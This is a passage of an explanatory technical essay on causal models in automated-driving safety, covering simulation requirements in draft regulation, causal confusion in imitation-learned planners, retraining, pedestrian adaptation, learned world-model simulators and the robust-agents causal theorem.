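According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. Manufacturers must combine simulation with track tests and real driving. *Simulation Just Became a Legal Requirement*, an account of the draft by rFpro, which sells simulation software, lists what manufacturers must document about their simulators: scope, limitations, assumptions, sources of uncertainty and estimates of numerical error. They must also explain any discrepancy between simulated and real results.

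A European Union regulation, available on EUR-Lex, already sets criteria for judging results from virtual tests of fully automated vehicles. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until at least July 2027.

Asking manufacturers to list their assumptions is sensible because the list should include any assumption about why drivers take over. Asking them to explain discrepancies is a weaker safeguard. A simulator that predicts crashes in 5% of near misses matches the safety driver's log perfectly, which leaves no discrepancy to explain, even if the rate without the driver would be 50%. Track tests can expose this error because the tester decides what the car does. For each important claim, an approval authority could therefore ask whether the supporting comparison used actions that someone assigned or actions that a driver chose.

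The UN group is now working on a second phase, which includes the testing and credibility provisions. Japan has asked it to consider end-to-end systems, in which one network does everything from perception to decisions. In its paper, Japan raises concerns that it is hard to reproduce the behaviour of such systems and to find the root cause of an accident. End-to-end systems also make the data harder to use. In the example of the 800 takeovers, the range narrowed to 21% because the planner had a logged command and a separate braking equation. A single network may not produce a list of detected pedestrians, and an engineer would have fewer intermediate steps to check.

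## Changed conditions, retraining and learned simulators

Every calculation with the model so far has relied on the assumption that when an engineer changes one rule, the others stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for the physics of braking. Rain lowers the deceleration B, but V²/(2B) still gives the right braking distance. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) explains why the assumption is useful: if new conditions change only a few mechanisms, an agent with the right causal model has to update only those.

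A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers gathered their data and those in which the system operates. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sorts shifts by the component that changes. For the car, pedestrians might start stepping out at closer range, the brakes might wear, or a workshop might fit a different camera. In a model built from physical laws, each of these shifts changes one equation or one distribution. However, a learned component's error rates can also change when something with no arrow to that component in the graph changes.

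### Fog on unlit roads

Suppose an engineer's error table lists a detector's miss rate for pedestrians in fog as 30%. This is an average of 50% on unlit roads and 10% on lit ones, since half of the roads in the test were unlit. If the company moves its cars to a district where nine roads in ten are unlit, the miss rate in fog becomes 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 10%, or 46%. The rate rises because more of the roads are unlit, although the network and the fog are the same.

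An intervention inside the model can cause the same error. Suppose the engineer asks whether the car would be safer if it avoided busy streets. The model has an arrow from the route to traffic but none from the route to misses in fog. If quiet streets have fewer lamps, the new route also raises the 30% miss rate in fog, so the model predicts too few misses.

If the engineer knows about the lamps, they can solve the problem by using separate rows for lit and unlit roads, as with the bright and dark taxiway images earlier. An engineer who has never thought of lamps can still find that something is missing by comparing districts. With 1,000 independent images of pedestrians in fog from each of two districts, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 4 percentage points, so a difference between 30% and 46% would stand out.

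The comparison doesn't show which variable is missing, though, and a network may rely on an image pattern that nobody has named. The number of rows also grows quickly as conditions are added. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 combinations, many of which will be rare in any test.

### The brake light on the dashboard

A change to the system can also lead it into situations that its training data never contained. The classic case comes from imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive by predicting a human driver's actions from camera images. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes two such networks. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard covered. Both predict the recorded driver's actions well, but only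 the second drives well on the road, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

Training doesn't expose the mistake because the rule "brake if the light is on" is right in almost every image. In a hypothetical ten-minute recording at ten images a second, there are 6,000 images, and the driver brakes ten times. The rule is wrong only in the images where the driver starts or stops braking, so it is right in about 5,980 of them, or 99.7%. Yet a car that follows this rule never brakes, because the light stays off until something presses the pedal. A person controlled the light in the recordings, so giving the network control of the car is an intervention that destroys the correlation it learned.

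De Haan and colleagues tested this on video games by printing the player's previous action in a corner of the image. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted unseen demonstrations better but played worse. They also cite an earlier driving experiment in a realistic video game, where giving the network the car's past positions improved its predictions, but human interventions rose from 1.30 to 2.94 and collisions from 3.38 to 6.49 on the experiment's scale. The collision figures varied widely, so they would be weak evidence alone, but de Haan and colleagues cite two other driving studies in which adding history also hurt performance.

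They remedy this by training one network that can drive with any subset of its inputs switched off, then finding the right subset by trying subsets out or by asking an expert what to do. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with the narrower case in which a network repeats its previous action, and its method needs no trial driving during training.

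### Planners that follow their own speed

Causal confusion persists despite these remedies. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) found that the car's own speed, acceleration and heading largely determined the paths that planners predicted on the recorded drives in nuScenes. About three-quarters of nuScenes is straight driving, so predicting that the car will continue as before is usually accurate.

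*Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) tested this with an intervention that gave two planners a false speed for the car. One was VAD, and the other was the paper's own planner, AdaptiveAD, which processes the scene and the car's motion separately before combining them. The path error is the average distance from the recorded path, and the driving score comes from a closed-loop simulator.

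| Speed given to the planner | VAD: path error | VAD: driving score | AdaptiveAD: path error | AdaptiveAD: driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.61 m | 44.35 | 0.47 m | 49.47 |
| Half | 3.05 m | 41.22 | 2.41 m | 45.81 |
| Zero | 5.54 m | 14.63 | 4.08 m | 19.91 |

AdaptiveAD does better throughout, but it also deteriorates badly when its speed input is zero. These figures overstate the confusion, however, because a planner should plan a different path at a speed of zero than at 15 metres per second. In the rows for half speed, VAD's path error is five times as large but its driving score falls by only 7%, so the error on recordings is a poor guide to driving performance.

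A more telling test would leave the speed unchanged and remove the reason for braking. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, did this with five small vision-language models, which take video and produce text. The models watched the moments before real accidents and chose whether to stop, slow down or keep going. Oh and Lee then hid either the object that was about to cause the accident, an irrelevant object or a patch of background. One model changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when the cause was hidden, 45.7% when the irrelevant object was hidden and 45.8% when the background was hidden. People mostly changed their decisions only when the real cause was hidden.

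Some driving models explain their decisions in words, but a fluent explanation is poor evidence about which causal rule the planner follows. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have proceeded if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, where guessing would score roughly 46%, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered more accurately did not tend to plan more accurate paths.

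These are research models, and a company's own planner may be much better. But closed-loop driving remains hard for published planners trained by imitation. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) attributes the gap between performance on recordings and in closed-loop driving to causal confusion. It reports a mean success rate of just under 49% with its remedy, on the same simulator that produced the driving scores above.

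### After an update

Developers often retrain their networks, and each retraining replaces the rule that the causal model describes. Most of the causal model can stay. If developers retrain only the example car's detector, an engineer can sort the model's parts as follows.

| Part of the model | After retraining the detector |
|---|---|
| Braking physics and road grip | Keep |
| Weather, traffic and pedestrians | Keep, unless people adapt |
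| Code of the planner and tracker | Keep, but check every threshold on detection scores |
| Detection delay | Measure again |
| Misses and false detections in each condition | Measure again |
| How long misses last | Measure again |
| How often camera and lidar miss the same person | Measure again |
| Surrogates fitted to runs with the old detector | Fit again |

The thresholds need checking because the new network may score the same object differently. If the planner brakes at scores above 0.5 and a pedestrian who used to score 0.6 now scores 0.45, the car no longer brakes, even though the planner is unchanged. Fault injection results mostly still hold. Six missed images in a row still cause a collision on a dry road, because the tester specified the misses by hand, but the probability of six misses in a row has to be estimated from the new detector.

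Remeasuring only the condition that the developers meant to improve is risky, because training adjusts weights that the network uses for everything. Chembu and colleagues compared driving models with the general-purpose models they came from and found that training for driving had lowered scores on the causal questions by 2 to 34 percentage points. Oh and Lee saw a larger side effect when they added counterfactual explanations to the training data. On videos of normal driving, the share of needless decisions to stop or slow down rose from 25% to 69% in one model, and further training with rewards did not remove the difference. The same reason for remeasuring applies to a pedestrian detector, although these figures don't, because both studies concern models that produce language.

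A test set made up only of pedestrians whom the old detector missed can show improvement but not regression, because the old detector scored zero on it. Any new failures will be among the pedestrians whom the old detector found.

Before retraining, developers also need to know which rule was at fault. According to DoNews' *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？* (2026), a Chinese column about world models and roadworks, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June because some might enter closed construction zones on freeways. The column points out that a car could enter a closed zone because it failed to recognise the closure, or because it recognised some of the risk but gave priority to avoiding something else. Better perception would fix only the failure to recognise the closure.

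In a causal model of a past crash, the right equation for the detector is still the version that was in the car, even if the detector has since been retrained. A company that overwrites the old weights can no longer rerun that version.

### Pedestrians who learn what the car does

In the braking model, the gap G at which the pedestrian steps out is an outside variable, so nothing the engineer does to the car can change it. This assumption is reasonable for one encounter but may not hold over months. Suppose a company cuts the detection delay from 0.8 to 0.4 seconds in all its cars, so that they stop 6 metres sooner at 15 metres per second. If people who cross in front of these cars every day notice this and start accepting gaps 6 metres shorter, the whole safety gain disappears.

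*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) mentions a general version of the problem. Many methods for learning causal graphs assume that each mechanism is independent of the others, which amounts to assuming that no agents are present. An agent here is something that would act differently if it knew that the consequences of its actions had changed. A pedestrian's rule for stepping out depends on the car's rule for braking, so changing the braking rule can also change the pedestrian's rule.

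A randomised trial could easily miss this. If half the cars in a city have the new detector and pedestrians can't tell which, they will behave the same way around all of them. The trial will correctly measure the benefit under current habits, but not how habits would change if every car had the new detector. Comparing whole cities over a long period would be better, though cities differ in other ways. Adaptation can also help, for instance if drivers learn to keep their distance from a car that often brakes for shadows. It is probably safest to rerun the model with several plausible shifts in G and check whether the benefit remains.

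### How a learned simulator is trained

A learned simulator gets all its rules together from recordings, including how pedestrians behave. Most driving world models of this kind generate video. During training, the network receives a short recorded clip and the path the car then took, and learns to produce the video that followed. Some models do this by removing noise from a corrupted version of that video, and others predict it piece by piece. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, write the learned distribution as p(Y | H, a), the probability of a future Y given the history H and the car's action a.

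Waymo (2026) introduced such a model in February. It builds on Genie 3, a general world model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied set of videos. Further training taught Waymo's model to produce lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, rearrange the road users, or give the car a different path through a recorded drive. For example, Waymo says they can test whether the car could safely have driven more confidently instead of yielding. The announcement includes simulated scenes with tornadoes and an elephant, but no figures on how often the simulation responds correctly to a changed action.

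A learned simulator can produce a realistic video that shows the wrong response to a car's action. Suppose that, in 100 recorded encounters with a pedestrian at the kerb, 50 pedestrians intend to wait and 50 intend to cross. Drivers can usually tell which from the pedestrian's glance, but the video is too coarse to show it. The drivers keep going for 49 of the 50 who intend to wait and for one of the 50 who intend to cross. In the recordings, 98% of pedestrians therefore wait when the car keeps going, and a perfectly trained model will reproduce this. But if an engineer makes the car keep going every time, only 50% will wait, or fewer if some of them were waiting because they saw the car coming.

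This is the same problem as the safety driver's hidden knowledge in the previous section. According to Zhang and colleagues, giving the model an action is equivalent to intervening only if the recorded action carries no information about the world beyond what is in the recorded history. Sharper video would help if it showed the glance, because the glance would then be part of that history.

Another remedy is to train on drives in which someone assigned the car's actions. *ReSim* (2025) adds dangerous driving from a hand-written simulator, because real recordings show mostly careful driving and models trained on them make severe errors when the car does something else. *BranchDrive* (2026) provides simulations in which the car takes several different actions from the same starting point. Its creators caution that the outcomes are not evidence of exact causal effects in the real world. If the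 simulated pedestrians react unrealistically, a world model trained on the simulations will learn those reactions.

### Collisions that the model leaves out

Recordings also contain few accidents, since most dangerous moments in them end safely. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested how this affects such models, using dashcam videos of 100 real crashes. Each model received an image from shortly before the impact and the car's actual path, then generated the rest of the video. When the image came from half a second before impact, two existing models, Vista and GEM, produced a collision in 9% and 12% of cases respectively.

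In videos where the crash was avoided, the simulated car had most often left the path it had been given, for example by stopping. An engineer who asked what would happen if the car kept going could therefore get a video in which it stopped. In other videos, the vehicle ahead kept pace with the car, or a van vanished.

The researchers then trained their own model on both ordinary drives and accident videos, and it produced the collision in 86% of cases. It also wrongly produced a collision in 8% of 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, compared with 2% for the other two models. On nuScenes, none of the three models had a false-collision rate above 1%.

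That is a large improvement for spotting an imminent crash, but the model cannot be used to estimate a crash rate. About 40% of its training clips showed crashes, before the researchers repeated some clips to balance the manoeuvres. If one clip in 1,000 really led to a crash, a false collision rate of 8% would produce about 80 false collisions for every real one. Even a rate of 1% would produce about ten.

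The crash videos also test the model only under the action the driver took. A smaller experiment compared two actions, braking and continuing. The researchers drove a van towards a dummy pedestrian on a cart and used each model's videos to choose between them. Once the dummy had started to cross, Vista's videos led to the right choice in 30% of decisions and the new model's in all of them. Before that, Vista's videos always led to the right choice, while the new model's led to braking too early in 10% of decisions. There were only six trials, all at low speed. A choice counted as right if it matched what the safety driver did, and nobody could observe what would have followed the other choice.

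### The same second, run three times

A hand-written simulator can supply the missing outcome. Zhang and colleagues built 186 cases in CARLA and ran each three times. In the first run, something happens, such as a car emerging from a side street. The second repeats the event, but the test car takes a different action. The third keeps that new action but leaves out the event. They then gave two learned models the opening 1.5 seconds and the new action, and scored the videos the models generated from 0, if the video resembled the run without the event, to 1, if it matched the run with the event.

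The models scored between 0.24 and 0.38 on average, so their videos mostly resembled a world in which the event never happened. This isn't necessarily an error, because the opening seconds may not reveal that a car is about to emerge, and a model asked what tends to happen next can reasonably leave it out. It becomes an error if an investigator treats the video as an account of what would have happened on that occasion.

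To answer the investigator's question, Zhang and colleagues added the abduction step. They used the rest of the recording to work out where objects were, redrew them from the car's new position and used the learned model to fill the gaps. Scores rose to between 0.64 and 0.70. Redrawing the recorded objects and keeping the model's original video everywhere else gave 0.65 to 0.68, so almost all of the gain came from the recording, and the learned model mainly made the picture cleaner.

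The comparison covers one second, during which the other road users follow a script. Zhang and colleagues chose this design because people need about a second to react. The test therefore cannot show whether a simulated pedestrian would respond correctly to a car that brakes late, which is what an engineer replaying the Tempe crash would most need to know.

### What a robust agent must have learned

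A network trained on data may still be able to learn causes. Richens and Everitt proved that an agent that adapts well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment.

An agent's regret under a shift is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy under that shift, where utility is a number that measures how well things go. If the regret is at most δ for every shift in the set, an experimenter can reconstruct an approximate causal model from the agent's decisions alone. The model's error shrinks to zero as δ does, and for small δ it grows in proportion to δ.

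The proof relies on finding the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose braking carries a penalty of 1 and failing to brake for a hidden pedestrian carries a penalty of 100. A pedestrian is hidden in an unknown share r of encounters in fog, and in none in clear air. The experimenter tells the agent that there will be fog with probability q, and the agent must decide without seeing the weather. Braking is better when 100 × q × r is more than 1. If an optimal agent starts to brake at q = 0.2, the experimenter can infer from its behaviour alone that r is 5%. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.5, a switch at q = 0.2 shows only that r is between 2.5% and 7.5%.

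The theorem has demanding premises:

- The agent has low regret under all mixtures of local interventions, which change a variable without consulting any other. This includes variables that the agent cannot see.
- The agent knows which shift has occurred, and adapts without retraining.
- The best decision depends on the environment, so that no single policy is best everywhere.
- The agent's decision does not affect the variables that determine its utility.

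The last premise excludes a car in a closed loop, because the car's actions affect its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expected that they could drop this premise, and *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends the result to agents of this kind. The second premise is less restrictive than it looks, because an agent that copes with unknown shifts can also cope with known ones. The result holds only for "almost all" environments, which excludes finely balanced exceptions.

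The first premise is the hardest to satisfy for a deployed network. Good results in fog, at dusk and in rain cover only three of an enormous number of possible shifts, and the planners that failed when their speed input changed do not come close to satisfying the premise. The theorem also does not imply that training will produce an agent that satisfies it. Richens and Everitt stress that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and recordings of ordinary driving generally do not identify one.

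An engineer also can't tell what a network has learned by watching it drive well in ordinary conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) constructs two internal models that fit the same observed behaviour but favour opposite decisions after an intervention. Querying the network as in the proof is also difficult. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) points out that these theorems treat the agent as a function that takes a known task or set of conditions and returns a policy. A car on the road has no input labelled "30% chance of fog" and must work out the conditions from what it has seen. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes a planner that keeps probabilities for possible shifts as well as for the state of the road, but the actual shift presumably still has to be among those it considers.

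Even an agent that met every premise would reveal only the effects of interventions, not how one particular crash would have gone.

The theorem is perhaps more useful in reverse. If a network has not learned how fog, lamps and pedestrians are causally related, it must decide badly under some mixture of conditions, and engineers can search for that mixture in a simulator. Richens and Everitt tested their reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments, but each had only a yes-or-no decision and two hidden variables, which makes them much simpler than a street.
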